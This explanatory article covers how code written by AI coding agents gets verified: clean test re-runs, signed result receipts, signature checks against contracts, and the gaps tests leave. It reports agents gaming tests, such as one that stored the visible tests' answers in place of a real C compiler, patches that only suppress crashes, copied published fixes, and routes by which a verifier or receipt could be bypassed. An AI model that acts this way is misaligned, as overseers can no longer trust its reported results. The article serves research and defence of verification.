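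After its last test run, the agent also tidied up the function by shortening `sum(prices, Decimal(0))` to `sum(prices)`. Both versions give the same total for any order that contains items. For an empty order, however, the shorter version returns the integer 0, which doesn't have the `quantize` method that the function uses to round to the cent. An empty order without a discount now causes an error.

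The verifier copies the files, builds a clean container and runs `python -m pytest tests`. Pytest collects eleven tests. Ten pass, and the one for the empty order fails. The verifier rejects the code and reports the failed test and that `test_rounds_once` is missing.

Suppose the agent only deals with the failure. It restores the longer form of `sum` and hands the code in again:

| | First fresh run | After the repair |
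|---|---|---|
| Tests expected | 12 | 12 |
| Tests collected | 11 | 11 |
| Passed | 10 | 11 |
| Failed | 1 | 0 |
| Missing | 1 | 1 |
| Pytest's exit code | 1 | 0 |
| Verdict | Reject | Reject |

A verifier that checks only the exit code would accept the code on the second run. But if the orders in the other eleven tests have the same total under either rounding method, only the missing test can show whether the function rounds once or item by item.

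Comparing test names with the list would not detect a test that the agent saved with the right name but the wrong expected answer. If the task-setter writes the tests as well as naming them, the verifier can replace the agent's tests with its own copies.

### A software factory that signs its test results

In a November 2026 paper, Hua describes an attempt to do this outside a benchmark, in a software factory, which is a system that takes in programming tasks, assigns them to agents, checks the results and publishes them. Hua's serves six business projects, most of them in healthcare and care for the elderly. Hua alone designed, runs and evaluated it, and its repository covered only about four weeks of work when the data ended.

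The factory runs its checks on a host outside the agent's sandbox. The host then issues a receipt, which it digitally signs with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can detect whether somebody has altered the receipt or signed it with a different key. Each receipt identifies the project, the task and the version of the code the agent started from, and includes hashes of the delivered files and the environment. It is valid for at most an hour.

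Hua tested whether the factory would refuse bad receipts. It rejected receipts that were tampered with, signed with the wrong key or expired. It also rejected a receipt when the task, starting version or environment no longer matched, or when the code had changed after it was signed. It accepted the unaltered receipt. In a trial on a real machine, a deliberately broken change failed the checks and the repaired version passed.

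The matching worked in the cases Hua tried, but these trials do not show that the factory lets through less bad code than before, and Hua has no figures from normal operation that could show this. The design resembles an earlier system, Proof-or-Stop, which also tied evidence to hashes of the code and of the commands used to check it.

Hua also reports a set of test results that changed with the sandbox:

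| Where the suite ran | Failures | Errors | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the restricted sandbox | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| In an external sandbox | 7 | 12 | 4 |
| Baseline | 7 | 12 | 4 |

Hua leaves the cause of the extra failures undetermined. The factory's original summary blamed the restricted sandbox, which would fit with the agent's change being harmless. The external run's totals do match the baseline's exactly, but the records contain only totals, so the seven tests that failed in the external run may not be the seven that failed in the baseline. The records also omit where the baseline ran and whether the code and packages were the same inside and outside the sandbox. If the factory had stored the name and result of every test, together with hashes of the code and the environment, somebody could have settled the question.

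Hua also acknowledges that the separation is incomplete. The checks and the publishing step run on the same virtual machine under the same user account, and the program that schedules the work holds an administrator's token. An attacker with that access could bypass the verifier. None of the trials had an agent try to reach the verifier, so nobody knows how well the separation would hold.

Hua's sources leave two further points open. The listed contents of a receipt do not include which set of checks the host ran. If nothing else records this, an agent could present a receipt from before the task-setter added a test, as long as the code and environment had not changed and the one-hour limit had not passed. The host also has to run the agent's code to test it, and the sources do not explain what keeps that code away from the signing key. Any verifier that re-runs tests has this second problem.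 In BOBA-Bench, the agent's code runs without special privileges in a copy that the grader discards afterwards.

### What a clean re-run proves

If every step works, the verifier knows that the code with this hash passes these tests in this environment.

The result is only as reliable as the tests, which may be weak or wrong. In another of Hua's cases, the factory and a general-purpose agent application each repaired a fault that left an outdated request for clarification on the screen. Before either delivered its work, Hua had written 35 checks for the server and 38 for the user interface. The original code failed 18 of the server checks and 32 of the interface checks, while both repaired versions passed all 73. But one repaired version still showed "clarification needed" on a page after the user had answered, because no check covered that situation.

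The environment also affects the result, though usually not by much. Ding and colleagues re-ran 1,929 archived evaluations of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and got a different verdict in 23 of them, or 1.19%. In seven cases, the list of required tests had changed since the original run. Nine depended on a web page that the new environment could not reach. The remaining seven, all on one task, differed from the archive on the first machine but matched it on a second, and the researchers could not find out why. Such differences are much easier to explain if the verifier records its list of tests and its environment along with the verdict.

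Passing tests also give little evidence about ways of calling the function that the tests don't cover. The shop's twelve tests all supply the discount by name, so they would still pass if the agent had left the asterisk out of the signature.

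## The case for parsing the file and comparing signatures with a contract

The task-setter could catch a missing asterisk with a thirteenth test that passes the discount by position and expects an error, but every function would need tests like that for every way of calling it. A parser gives the verifier the whole signature at once. Parsing needs no working environment, takes little time and runs none of the agent's code.

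### From the saved file to a signature

Suppose the agent's file contains this definition:

```python
def order_total(prices, *, discount=0) -> Decimal:
    total = sum(prices, Decimal(0)) * (1 - discount)
    return total.quantize(Decimal("0.01"))
```

The function `ast.parse` turns the text of the file into a tree. The part of the tree for `order_total`, slightly shortened, looks like this:

```
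FunctionDef(
    name='order_total',
    args=arguments(
        args=[arg(arg='prices')],
        kwonlyargs=[arg(arg='discount')],
        kw_defaults=[Constant(value=0)]),
    body=[...],
    returns=Name(id='Decimal'))
```

The inner list `args` holds the ordinary parameters in order, and `kwonlyargs` holds the ones after the asterisk. Each `arg` node contains the parameter's name and its annotation, if it has one. The field `returns` holds the return annotation. The checker has to detect when the agent leaves out the asterisk, which moves `discount` from `kwonlyargs` to `args` and its default value, 0, from `kw_defaults` to `defaults`.

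Defaults are easy to misread. According to Python's documentation, `kw_defaults` marks a required keyword-only parameter with `None`, but `defaults` has no placeholders, so if it is shorter than the list of parameters, its values belong to the last ones. In *Python AST module, missing and cannot find keyword arguments for a ast.FunctionDef?*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, a programmer couldn't find the defaults of two ordinary parameters and pointed to an empty `kw_defaults`, but both values were in `defaults`. A checker that looked for them only in `kw_defaults` would treat these optional parameters as required.

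Types are harder to compare because the tree contains only what the programmer wrote. `Decimal`, `decimal.Decimal` and `"Decimal"` usually refer to the same type, but the parser produces a different node for each. A checker has to read the import statements to determine whether they match, or else abstain. Python also doesn't enforce annotations, so a function annotated with `-> Decimal` can return an integer.

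The checker also has to find the right definition. If a file defines `order_total` twice, the later definition replaces the earlier one, and a line such as `order_total = old_total` further down replaces both. If the agent writes `async def`, the node has the same fields but belongs to a different class, `AsyncFunctionDef`. Calling that function returns an object that the caller must await to get the total. A checker that compares only the fields would miss the difference.

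### Files that do not parse

If the file breaks Python's grammar, `ast.parse` raises an error. This gives the verifier a clear result, since Python can't import such a file either.

Error-tolerant parsers, such as Tree-sitter, which several code editors use, return a tree even when a file contains syntax errors and mark the parts they could not read. Editors need this tolerance because code is often broken while somebody is typing it, and a harness could use it to tell an agent which functions look finished. But a tolerant parser is a poor basis for accepting code. In the astropy patch that left a stray piece of a signature in another file, a tolerant parser could have found the right signatures on the two functions the agent was meant to change. A strict parser would have rejected the damaged file, provided that the verifier parsed every delivered file and not just those in the contract.

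Even a strict parse doesn't guarantee that the code can run. In an example from Python's documentation, a file containing only `return 42` parses but doesn't compile, because a return statement has to be inside a function. The verifier can catch this by compiling the file without running it. It should also use the Python version that will run the code, because the grammar changes between releases. According to the documentation, a large or complex enough input can crash the interpreter, so the verifier should run the parser in a separate process and not count a crash as a pass.

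### Importing the module instead

The verifier could also import the module and read the signature with Python's `inspect.signature`, which lists each parameter's name, default and annotation, and how a caller may pass it. Importing the module settles some questions that parsing leaves open, such as which of two definitions is in force.

However, importing a module runs its top-level statements, which can do anything the agent's code has permission to do. This may be acceptable inside a sandbox, since the verifier runs the tests there anyway. The bigger problem is that the agent's code can influence the process that reports the signature. If a function has an attribute called `__signature__`, Python may report the signature stored there, so one assignment could make `order_total` appear to match the contract, whatever arguments it really accepts. Reading the annotations can also run code.

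The main reason to import the file is to find out what decorators have done. A decorator is a function that takes another function and returns a replacement. Suppose the agent applies one to `order_total` by writing `@audited` above it, and the replacement also requires a `user` keyword argument so that it can log who made each call. Every call that the contract allows now fails. The tree includes the decorator, but the signature below it still matches the contract exactly.

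Importing the file doesn't necessarily reveal the change. Many decorators use `functools.wraps`, which stores a link from the replacement to the original function. As a developer explains on Python's bug tracker, `inspect.signature` follows these links automatically, so by default it would report the original function's signature. The verifier can turn this off to see the replacement and its required `user` parameter, but replacements often list everything else only as `*args` and `**kwargs`, which stand for any further arguments. *Improved signature reporting*, from the documentation of the third-party library sigtools, describes a function that accounts for the parameters a decorator adds or removes.

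In this example, though, any of the shop's twelve tests would fail immediately because of a missing argument. A verifier that also runs the tests can therefore parse the file to check the signature and rely on the tests for most decorators.

### Two meanings of "matches the contract"

Once the verifier has the signature, it needs a rule for comparing it with the contract. Under the *identity test*, the two signatures must be the same, including names, order, defaults, annotations and how callers may pass each parameter. Under the *call test*, the function must accept every call the contract allows, but it may accept others.

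The shop's contract allows four forms of call. The caller can pass `prices` by position or by name, and pass `discount` by name or leave it out. The table shows what happens to each form if the agent changes the signature.

| What the agent wrote | Identical? | Contract calls accepted | Calls that break |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(prices, *, discount=0)` | Yes | 4 of 4 | None |
| `(prices, *, rate=0)` | No | 2 of 4 | Those that pass a discount |
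| `(items, *, discount=0)` | No | 2 of 4 | Those that pass `prices` by name |
| `(prices, *, discount)` | No | 2 of 4 | Those that leave the discount out |
| `(prices, discount=0)` | No | 4 of 4 | None |
| `(prices, *, discount=0, currency="EUR")` | No | 4 of 4 | None |
| `(*args, **kwargs)` | No | 4 of 4 | None, until the body rejects something |

Renaming `discount` to `rate` fails both tests. `order_total(prices, discount=d)` raises an error because the function no longer has a parameter of that name. Calls without a discount still work, so a test suite with only full-price orders would pass.

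Leaving out the asterisk fails the identity test but passes the call test. All existing calls still work, and callers can now also write `order_total(prices, d)`.

The verifier can run the call test without importing anything. Python's `Signature` objects have a method called `bind`, which checks whether a set of arguments fits a signature without calling the function. The verifier can build such an object from the parsed tree and try the four calls on it. The number of possible calls grows quickly with the number of parameters, so for longer signatures it is easier to compare the parameters one by one. If the contract has no `*args` or `**kwargs`, and neither does the function, four conditions are enough:

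- Every parameter that callers may name keeps its name.
- Every parameter that they may pass by position keeps its position.
- No optional parameter becomes required.
- Every new parameter is optional.

The call test suits someone who only wants existing code to keep working, but it accepts `discount=1` as the default, which would make every order free unless a discount is stated. It also accepts `*args` and `**kwargs`, which don't show what the function does with its arguments.

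There is also a case for keeping the asterisk, because without it programmers can write calls such as `order_total(prices, 2)`, which don't show whether the 2 is a fraction or a sum of money. The agent in an earlier example confused those two. Once other programmers have written such calls, restoring the asterisk will break them. Since the agent can fix the signature by adding two characters, the verifier may as well require an exact match for new code. If the function already has callers, the task-setter may prefer to review a harmless difference before rejecting the work.

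### A checker for teams of coding agents

*AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a signature checker in detail. AECP is a protocol for several coding agents that build one program together. A leader agent divides the program into modules and assigns them to workers. The workers can't send each other free-form messages. Instead, the worker responsible for a module publishes a contract that lists the functions and classes the module will provide.

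From this contract, the harness generates stubs, which are placeholders with the declared signatures but no working code. A worker who needs `order_total` can import the stub and write code that calls it before the real function exists. When the responsible worker submits the module, the checker parses it and compares it with the latest contract. It does not import the module, run any of its code or ask a language model. It checks six things:

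1. The source parses, and every declared name exists and is of the right kind, such as a function or a class.
2. The positional and keyword-only parameters match.
3. The annotations of parameters and return values agree, where both sides have them.
4. No return statement with a literal value contradicts the declared return type or the declared keys of a dictionary.
5. Every class that modules share has the attributes in its declaration.
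6. No stub remains in place of real code.

The fourth check compares the function's return statements with the return type in its signature. Suppose the agent fixes the shop's empty-order bug by adding `if not prices: return 0`. The annotated return type is still `Decimal`, but a literal 0 is an integer, so the checker should report a contradiction. It couldn't check `return total.quantize(...)` this way, because that value's type depends on what another function returns.

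Each comparison between a module and the contract therefore has three possible results. A pass means the checker completed the comparison and found no mismatch, a fail means the source proves a mismatch, and an abstention means the source is not enough to tell whether there is one. The checker rejects the module if any comparison fails. Otherwise it accepts the module, however many abstentions there are.

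The rules for particular Python constructs determine how much these verdicts are worth:

| In the source | What the checker does |
|---|---|
| `*args` or `**kwargs` | Abstains on how callers may call the function |
| A missing annotation | Abstains on the type |
| Default values | Does not compare them |
| A decorator on a function | Reads the signature as written below it |
| `@overload`, which declares alternative signatures | Checks the final definition, the one that contains the code |
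| A dataclass without its own constructor | Derives the constructor from the annotated fields |
| A constructor inherited from another class | Abstains on the constructor |
| A class based on `NamedTuple`, `TypedDict`, `Enum` or `Protocol` | Abstains on the constructor |
| An attribute created neither in the class body nor in the constructor, for example at runtime | Does not recognise it |
| An imported, aliased or re-exported name | Does not count it; the module itself must define the name at its top level |

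The rule for decorators seems too permissive. `order_total` with `@audited` would pass, even though every contract call to it fails. A decorator can change a function's parameters at least as much as inheritance can change a constructor, so it would be more consistent for the checker to abstain on any decorator it doesn't support.

The check can reject working code when a package re-exports a name. Packages often define a function in one file and import it into another to give users a shorter import path. `from shop import order_total` would then work, but the check would reject the code if the contract placed the function in `shop` itself. The contract has to name the module that contains the definition.

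Xue and colleagues used the checker while Claude Opus 4.6 worked on NL2Repo, a benchmark in which agents build 104 Python libraries from written descriptions. The checker rejected 16% of submissions, and in 54% of the tasks it found a violation in at least one submission. These figures measure how often code broke the agents' own contracts under these rules. Xue and colleagues don't say how many of the rejected modules would have caused trouble for a caller, so the number of bugs prevented is unknown.

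### What sharing contracts saved

Mismatched interfaces can cause a team a lot of rework. Xue and colleagues had a language model label the logs of a team that communicated through ordinary messages. By its labels, 22.2% of the tokens (the units of text that a model processes) went to rework caused by incompatible decisions in different modules. The researchers checked 50 of the flagged events, which included repeated exploration as well as rework, and agreed with every label.

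The comparison to find where AECP saves tokens started with a team whose workers build their modules separately while a manager merges the results. That team used an average of 12.31 million tokens per task. When the workers shared one workspace and the harness passed on their findings, the average fell to 9.17 million. Adding contracts reduced it by a further 13.2%, to 7.96 million.

The last step added the contracts, stubs, change notices and checker together, so the checker's share of the saving is unknown. The saving is also only relative to other teams. A single agent used 6.43 million tokens on the same tasks. Across all the models and benchmarks tested, AECP used 46% more tokens than a single agent, and its average score was 10.6% higher.

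CodeTeam, another system in which agents share contracts, relies on tests to find mismatches. Xue and colleagues point out that CodeTeam can miss a mismatch if no test makes the affected call. This is the strongest reason for parsing in the shop's case as well. One agent writing one function has no teammates to coordinate with, but other code may call `order_total` in a way that none of the twelve tests does.

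### When the source does not settle the question

AECP in effect counts an abstention as a pass, because only a failure can block a module. Xue and colleagues describe the checker as a fast screen and leave the undecided properties to the workers' tests, but the protocol's rules include no step that checks whether such a test exists. When comparing parameters, the checker would abstain on a function that takes `*args` and `**kwargs` and let it through, and perhaps nobody would look at it again.

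Jaber and Jaber (2026), in *AUTO*, take the opposite view. Their compiler records an agent's decisions and turns the repetitive ones into small programs. It tests each program against the recorded decisions before releasing it, but doesn't check signatures. If a check can't be carried out, the result is inconclusive, which blocks the release just as a failure does.

That rule suits their system because a refusal does little harm. The original agent keeps making the decisions, more slowly and at a higher price. A verifier has no such fallback when it refuses a piece of code. If AECP blocked code on every abstention, it would hold up functions with missing annotations and many that return a computed value, probably including the correct `order_total` above. Neither paper compares the two rules on the same code, so there is no measurement of how many errors the stricter one would catch or how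 much good work it would delay.

Some abstentions are unnecessary if the verifier uses the identity test. The shop's contract contains no `*args`, so a function with `*args` has a different signature, and the checker can fail it without knowing what the body does. Other questions, such as whether the function returns a `Decimal`, can only be settled by running the code. For each of these, the verifier could accept the code only if it also passes a test from the task-setter's list that covers the question, and record in the verdict which check settled it.

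### Who may change the contract

A contract is an independent standard only if the coding agent can't adjust it to fit the code, and in AECP the agent can. The leader's plan lists most functions by name and kind, and the leader is instructed not to guess how callers will call them. The worker who will write a function then declares its parameters. If the checker rejects the code, that worker may correct the code or publish a revised contract.

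A worker who had promised `discount` but written `rate` could change the contract to `rate` and resubmit the same code. The harness would notify every worker registered as a user of the function and stop them from finishing until they had read the new version, though they would still have to adapt their own code. The harness sent such notices in 62% of the NL2Repo tasks.

The comparison is therefore partly between two statements by the same agent, but it can still catch slips. In an example from Xue and colleagues, a class should have an attribute called `errors`, but its constructor creates only `_problems`. The other workers have been relying on `errors`, so it is useful to find the mismatch before anyone combines the modules. A team also needs some way to revise an interface, because an agent's first idea of it may turn out to be impractical.

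The shop's website calls `order_total(prices, discount=d)`, but it isn't one of the workers that a harness can tell to read a new contract. The check protects callers like this only if the task-setter writes the contract, or at least approves it, before the agent writes the code. A contract derived from the finished function would match whatever the agent had written.

The verifier should also load its own copy of the contract from a place the agent can't write to, just as it restores the test configuration. If it stores a hash of the contract with the verdict and the hash of the files, anyone can later check which version of the contract the code satisfied. The agent may still find a problem with the contract, for example that a total makes no sense without a currency. It can then propose a change, but the old contract applies until the task-setter decides whether the callers can accommodate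 the change.

### Comparing two implementations with each other

If there is no fixed contract, a checker can still compare two pieces of code that are supposed to fit together. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested this with 51 tasks that each required writing a Python class. Two agents each wrote half of the methods without seeing the other's work. To provoke conflicts, Chacón Sartori told one agent to store data in lists and the other to use dictionaries, which look up values by key. A program then joined the halves and ran the benchmark's tests.

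The agents received one of four versions of the specification, from full descriptions with examples down to bare signatures. On average, the joined classes passed 58.2% of their tests with the full version and 24.6% with bare signatures. When a single agent wrote the whole class, the figures were 88.6% and 55.8%, although that agent had the advantage of seeing how the class stored its data.

Before the tests ran, a detector parsed both halves and looked for conflicts, such as one agent treating a field as a list while the other treated it as a dictionary. Chacón Sartori counted a task as failed if the joined class passed fewer than half of its tests, and as flagged if the detector found at least one conflict. Across the 204 combinations of task and specification, the detector flagged 78 of the 124 failures (62.9% recall). It also flagged 26 tasks that had not failed, so its precision was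 75.0%.

| What the agents received | Tasks that failed (of 51) | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions and examples | 18 | 23 | 43.5% | 55.6% |
| Descriptions without examples | 28 | 23 | 69.6% | 57.1% |
| Simplified descriptions | 35 | 28 | 82.1% | 65.7% |
| Signatures only | 43 | 30 | 96.7% | 67.4% |

The rise in precision from 43.5% to 96.7% overstates the detector's improvement, because more tasks failed when the descriptions were thinner. A detector that flagged every task would have had a precision of 35% with full descriptions and 84% with bare signatures, where 43 of the 51 tasks failed. The detector did become more reliable as the descriptions got thinner. It wrongly flagged 13 of the 33 successful tasks with full descriptions and one of eight with bare signatures, but eight tasks are too few to say how much it improved. It also missed between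 33% and 44% of the failures, depending on the level of description. It can miss a failure when, for instance, two agents both use dictionaries but disagree about the keys.

Chacón Sartori then tried to find out whether the conflict reports help with repairs. In an experiment with 53 tasks, two agents wrote their halves from bare signatures, and a third agent had to merge them:

| What the merging agent received | Without a conflict report | With a conflict report |
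|---|---|---|
| Signatures only | 52.7% of tests passed | 52.7% |
| The full specification | 88.9% | 82.3% |

The reports brought no improvement. When the merging agent had the full specification, it did slightly worse with a report than without one, though on 53 tasks the difference could be chance. With the specification alone, it matched a single agent working from the same specification, which passed 88.3%. Perhaps this is because an agent with the full specification can rewrite whatever doesn't fit.

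Reports from a contract checker could still be useful despite these results. A conflict report shows the merging agent that one half uses a list and the other a dictionary, but not which is right. A contract checker can identify the function that departs from an agreed standard, so the agent knows what to change.

One of the examples in the paper illustrates the difference. The class keeps students' grades, and its specification includes the method `add_student(self, name, grade, major)`. One agent wrote `add_student(self, student_id, name)` instead. A call with a name, a year and a subject would therefore fail whichever way the class stored its data. In all, five of the six methods that the two agents wrote have different parameters from the specification. The detector reported four conflicts, all about lists and dictionaries, because it compared the halves only with each other. A comparison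 with the specified signatures would have found the five methods immediately. (Both agents also named the class `Unknown`, so the specification may not have reached them as printed.)

The experiment is more informative about how much a contract should contain. Its thinnest specification, which contained only signatures, is close to the shop's one-line contract. With that specification, even the single agent, which had no partner to disagree with, had to guess the rest and passed only 55.8% of the tests.

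## Wrong code that passes both checks, and right code that fails them

An agent that has to guess can guess wrong and still pass both checks. Suppose it decides that the shop rounds each item and then adds them up:

```python
def order_total(prices, *, discount=0) -> Decimal:
    cent = Decimal("0.01")
    items = [(p * (1 - discount)).quantize(cent) for p in prices]
    return sum(items, Decimal(0))
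```

The signature matches the contract. If all twelve tests use single-item orders, as in an earlier example, and nobody has thought to write `test_rounds_once`, the tests also pass in a clean container. But the code rounds each item's discounted price before adding them up. With a 10% discount, three items at 0.33 each round from 0.297 to 0.30, for a total of 0.90. The correct total is 0.89, rounded once from 0.891.

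People who rely on fixed checks can answer that the list needs a thirteenth test. Those who want a reviewer would reply that no task-setter can foresee every test, so somebody has to read the finished code and work out what might be wrong with it. Which side has the better case depends on how much wrong code passes reasonable tests and how much right code the extra tests would reject.

### Behaviour that nobody tested

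Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured what an ordinary set of tests misses. They collected 112 security-relevant bugs from 84 open-source projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. Each bug came with an input that triggers it, the project's existing tests, and the new tests the developers added when they fixed it. The agents did not see the new tests.

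One of the bugs made PHP crash on the call `range(9.9, [])`, because the function handled a value as text when it wasn't text. The developers fixed it by correcting the condition that decides how to treat the two arguments. A more defensive patch raises an error at that point unless both arguments are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass all the old tests. But the defensive patch makes `range(9.9, '0')` fail, which PHP is supposed to accept by converting the text to a number. Only the developers' new test includes that call. Comparing signatures wouldn't reveal the problem, because neither patch changes the function's parameters.

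Three models attempted all 112 bugs:

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the old tests | Passed the developers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 101 cases, but 33 of those patches failed the new tests. Only six of its patches failed the old tests, so at least 27 of the 33 would have passed a verifier that ran the crashing input and all the old tests.

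Some of the 33 may be acceptable, since a developer's test can be narrower than the bug requires. Each model had only one run, and the projects are probably better maintained than most. Still, the share of crash-stopping patches that failed the new tests fell only from 43.7% to 32.7% between the oldest and the newest model. Tests that check only for the crash are becoming less informative as models improve. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol passes 97.3% of the 300 tasks in SEC-bench, which runs one known input per bug. The researchers suspect that some of these patches merely suppress the crash, or that the model remembers the published fix.

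*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), which tests agents on operating-system kernel crashes, describes how a patch can suppress a crash. The patch may set a variable to a valid value where it should return an error code, so the failure continues silently. It may also stop the crash but leave related data or error handling in an inconsistent state.

A task-setter can find some of the gaps in a test suite by breaking the code on purpose. Republic World's *AI-Generated Code Has a Testing Problem. Here's How to Address It* gives the example of a shop where refunds above $500 need a manager's approval. If the tests still pass after somebody removes the approval check, they don't cover it. The task-setter could also swap in the version of `order_total` that rounds each item, see all twelve tests pass, and add a test for an order with three items. Done by hand, this works only for mistakes that somebody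 thinks of making. Programs that make small changes automatically can try many more, but they may not try the rounding change.

### Tests with the same mistake as the code

If the agent writes the tests itself, it can repeat its misreading in them, as it did with the discount earlier. Here it would test an order of three items at 0.33 and give 0.90 as the expected answer.

The tests now cover the behaviour, so a line-coverage tool would show no gaps. Breaking the code on purpose to see whether the tests fail gives false reassurance, too. The agent's test fails even when somebody swaps in the correct function, which makes the test look sensitive. Someone else has to work out the expected answers from the task rather than from the code.

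### Code fitted to the tests that the agent can see

The task-setter's tests are less useful if the agent can run them while it works, because it may write code that fits the tests better than the task. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 30 large programming tasks. They ranged in size from a parser for the data format JSON, about 1,500 lines long in the researchers' own version, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

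Each task comes with a written description, visible tests and held-out tests. The visible tests try one feature at a time. The held-out tests combine features in ways that the description already requires, and the researchers' own solution passes both sets. They score an agent by the gap:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Most agents got nearly full marks on the visible tests. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests, depending on how the surrounding software chose which version of the code to develop further.

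In the most extreme case, the agent had to write a C compiler. It delivered a program that stored the answers to the visible tests and could not compile anything else. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software steering the run chose the version with the higher visible-test score and discarded the real compiler. A harness that sends code back until the visible tests pass risks the same outcome.

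Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature and the parts didn't work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. It could join two tables and group rows, but when a query did both, the grouping code didn't recognise columns that came from the join. The faulty `order_total` is a smaller example. It handles discounts and addition correctly on their own but fails when an order needs both.

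Zhao and colleagues seem to go too far in calling the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning that the agent raises its score at the expense of the real goal. A test that needs three features at once is harder to pass than a test that needs one, so an unfinished program would have a gap even if the agent hadn't tried to game the tests. The researchers also say that the database case was not deliberate. The agent's intent makes little difference to the verifier, because the code is wrong and passes the visible tests either way.

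The gap tends to grow with program size. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines. But size explains only a modest part of the variation, and `order_total` is so much smaller than any of these tasks that the figures don't apply to it.

Showing the agent better tests does not reliably solve the problem. Adding visible tests that combine features reduced the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed it on several others. Le and colleagues saw a related effect when they gave an agent the short Go programs that trigger the bugs. The agent improved mostly on those programs, stopping 59 of 62 crashes instead of 43, while the number of patches that passed the developers' tests rose only from 26 to 30.

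The defence is to hold back some tests that combine features. The verifier's feedback must also be limited, because a test is no longer held out once the agent has been told that it failed and why. Cuadron and Gupta's agents were told only that verification had failed, which reveals much less and still improved their results.

### Answers copied from somewhere else

An agent can pass even held-out tests by using someone else's solution. Le and colleagues describe one agent that found the published fix on the web, and another that closely followed an older fix for a related bug, almost line by line, after finding it in the project's history. They point out that a human developer would have searched the history too.

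Retrieving an existing fix may be common on public benchmarks. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro came from retrieving the fix. Scores fell sharply when the researchers closed off the project history and restricted internet access. The exact figure needs independent confirmation because an AI agent classified the solutions and the study comes from Cursor, which sells a coding tool.

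Whether this is a false accept depends on what the verifier is judging. If the shop wants a bug fixed and the agent copies a correct fix, accepting the code is right. But the result is a misleading measure of the agent's ability, because the agent may do much worse on a problem with no public solution. This matters to anyone who uses benchmark scores to decide how closely to check an agent's work.

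Neither re-running the tests nor parsing the files can show where code came from. The trajectory can show this, so auditing it is the better check for copied solutions. Terminal-Bench now requires the trajectory of every passing run on its leaderboard and gives no credit for solutions found on the internet.

Prevention is simpler. In Le and colleagues' standard set-up, the agent has no web tools and gets a copy of the project whose history contains only the faulty version. They warn that closing one route leaves others open. A benchmark should therefore also cut the agent's network access and keep the grader's files where the agent cannot read them.

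### Code that works but that maintainers would refuse

Maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, expect more from a contribution than passing tests. METR (2026) had four maintainers review 296 AI-written patches for scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The patches were attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of them had passed its tests.

The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore counted 68% acceptance as a score of 100%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the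 tests.

Maintainers refused patches for three main reasons: the patch did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Patches with either of the first two faults are wrong code that passed the tests. Patches refused only for poor quality may work correctly, so the share of passing patches that were wrong must be lower than half.

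The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and the most recent is Claude Sonnet 4.5. Current agents may do considerably better, so the share of their passing patches that are unfit to merge may be lower than half. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after criticism. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of better work.

Fixed checks could cover some of what maintainers look for. In an earlier study, METR (2025) also looked for missing tests, missing documentation, and problems with formatting or type annotations. Existing programs can detect most formatting and type annotation problems, but they are much less useful for deciding whether a fix is in the right place or too complicated.

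### Right code that the tests reject

Every test that the task-setter adds can also be wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that it had recommended to other developers. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* sorts the faults into four categories, which could affect the shop as follows:

| Fault in the task | What it might look like for `order_total` | Likely effect |
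|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | A test requires a helper function called `apply_discount`, which the task never mentions | Rejects right code |
| Underspecified description | A hidden test requires an error for negative prices, but the task says nothing about them | Rejects right code |
| Misleading description | The task says to round each item, but the test requires 0.89 | Rejects code that follows the task |
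| Low-coverage tests | Every test uses a single item | Accepts wrong code |

An automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). The two reviews overlapped on the type of fault in 74% of cases. They differed most over low-coverage tests, which an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers named these as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Both totals may be too low, because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag.

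Some of these faults are tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that specified a single space where the hidden test required two.

The best models nevertheless passed 80.3% of the benchmark, or about 587 tasks. The agents counted only 531 sound tasks, so these models must have passed at least 56 broken ones, and low-coverage tests account for only about 30 of those. The engineers' count puts these figures at 105 and 69. Either way, models passed dozens of tasks whose tests or descriptions should have made this difficult. They may have guessed correctly from the surrounding code, or they may have already known the answer. OpenAI found that on the older SWE-bench Verified, models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to succeed, because they knew details that the tests required and the descriptions left out.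 Unfair tests therefore give an advantage to code copied from the original, as well as rejecting right code.

Tests reject valid code more often in some benchmarks than in others. METR's maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues in SWE-bench Verified, which people had already screened for unfair tests, and found only one issue for which the tests had rejected a valid patch. Epoch AI once estimated that 5–10% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed, though OpenAI later stopped using it.

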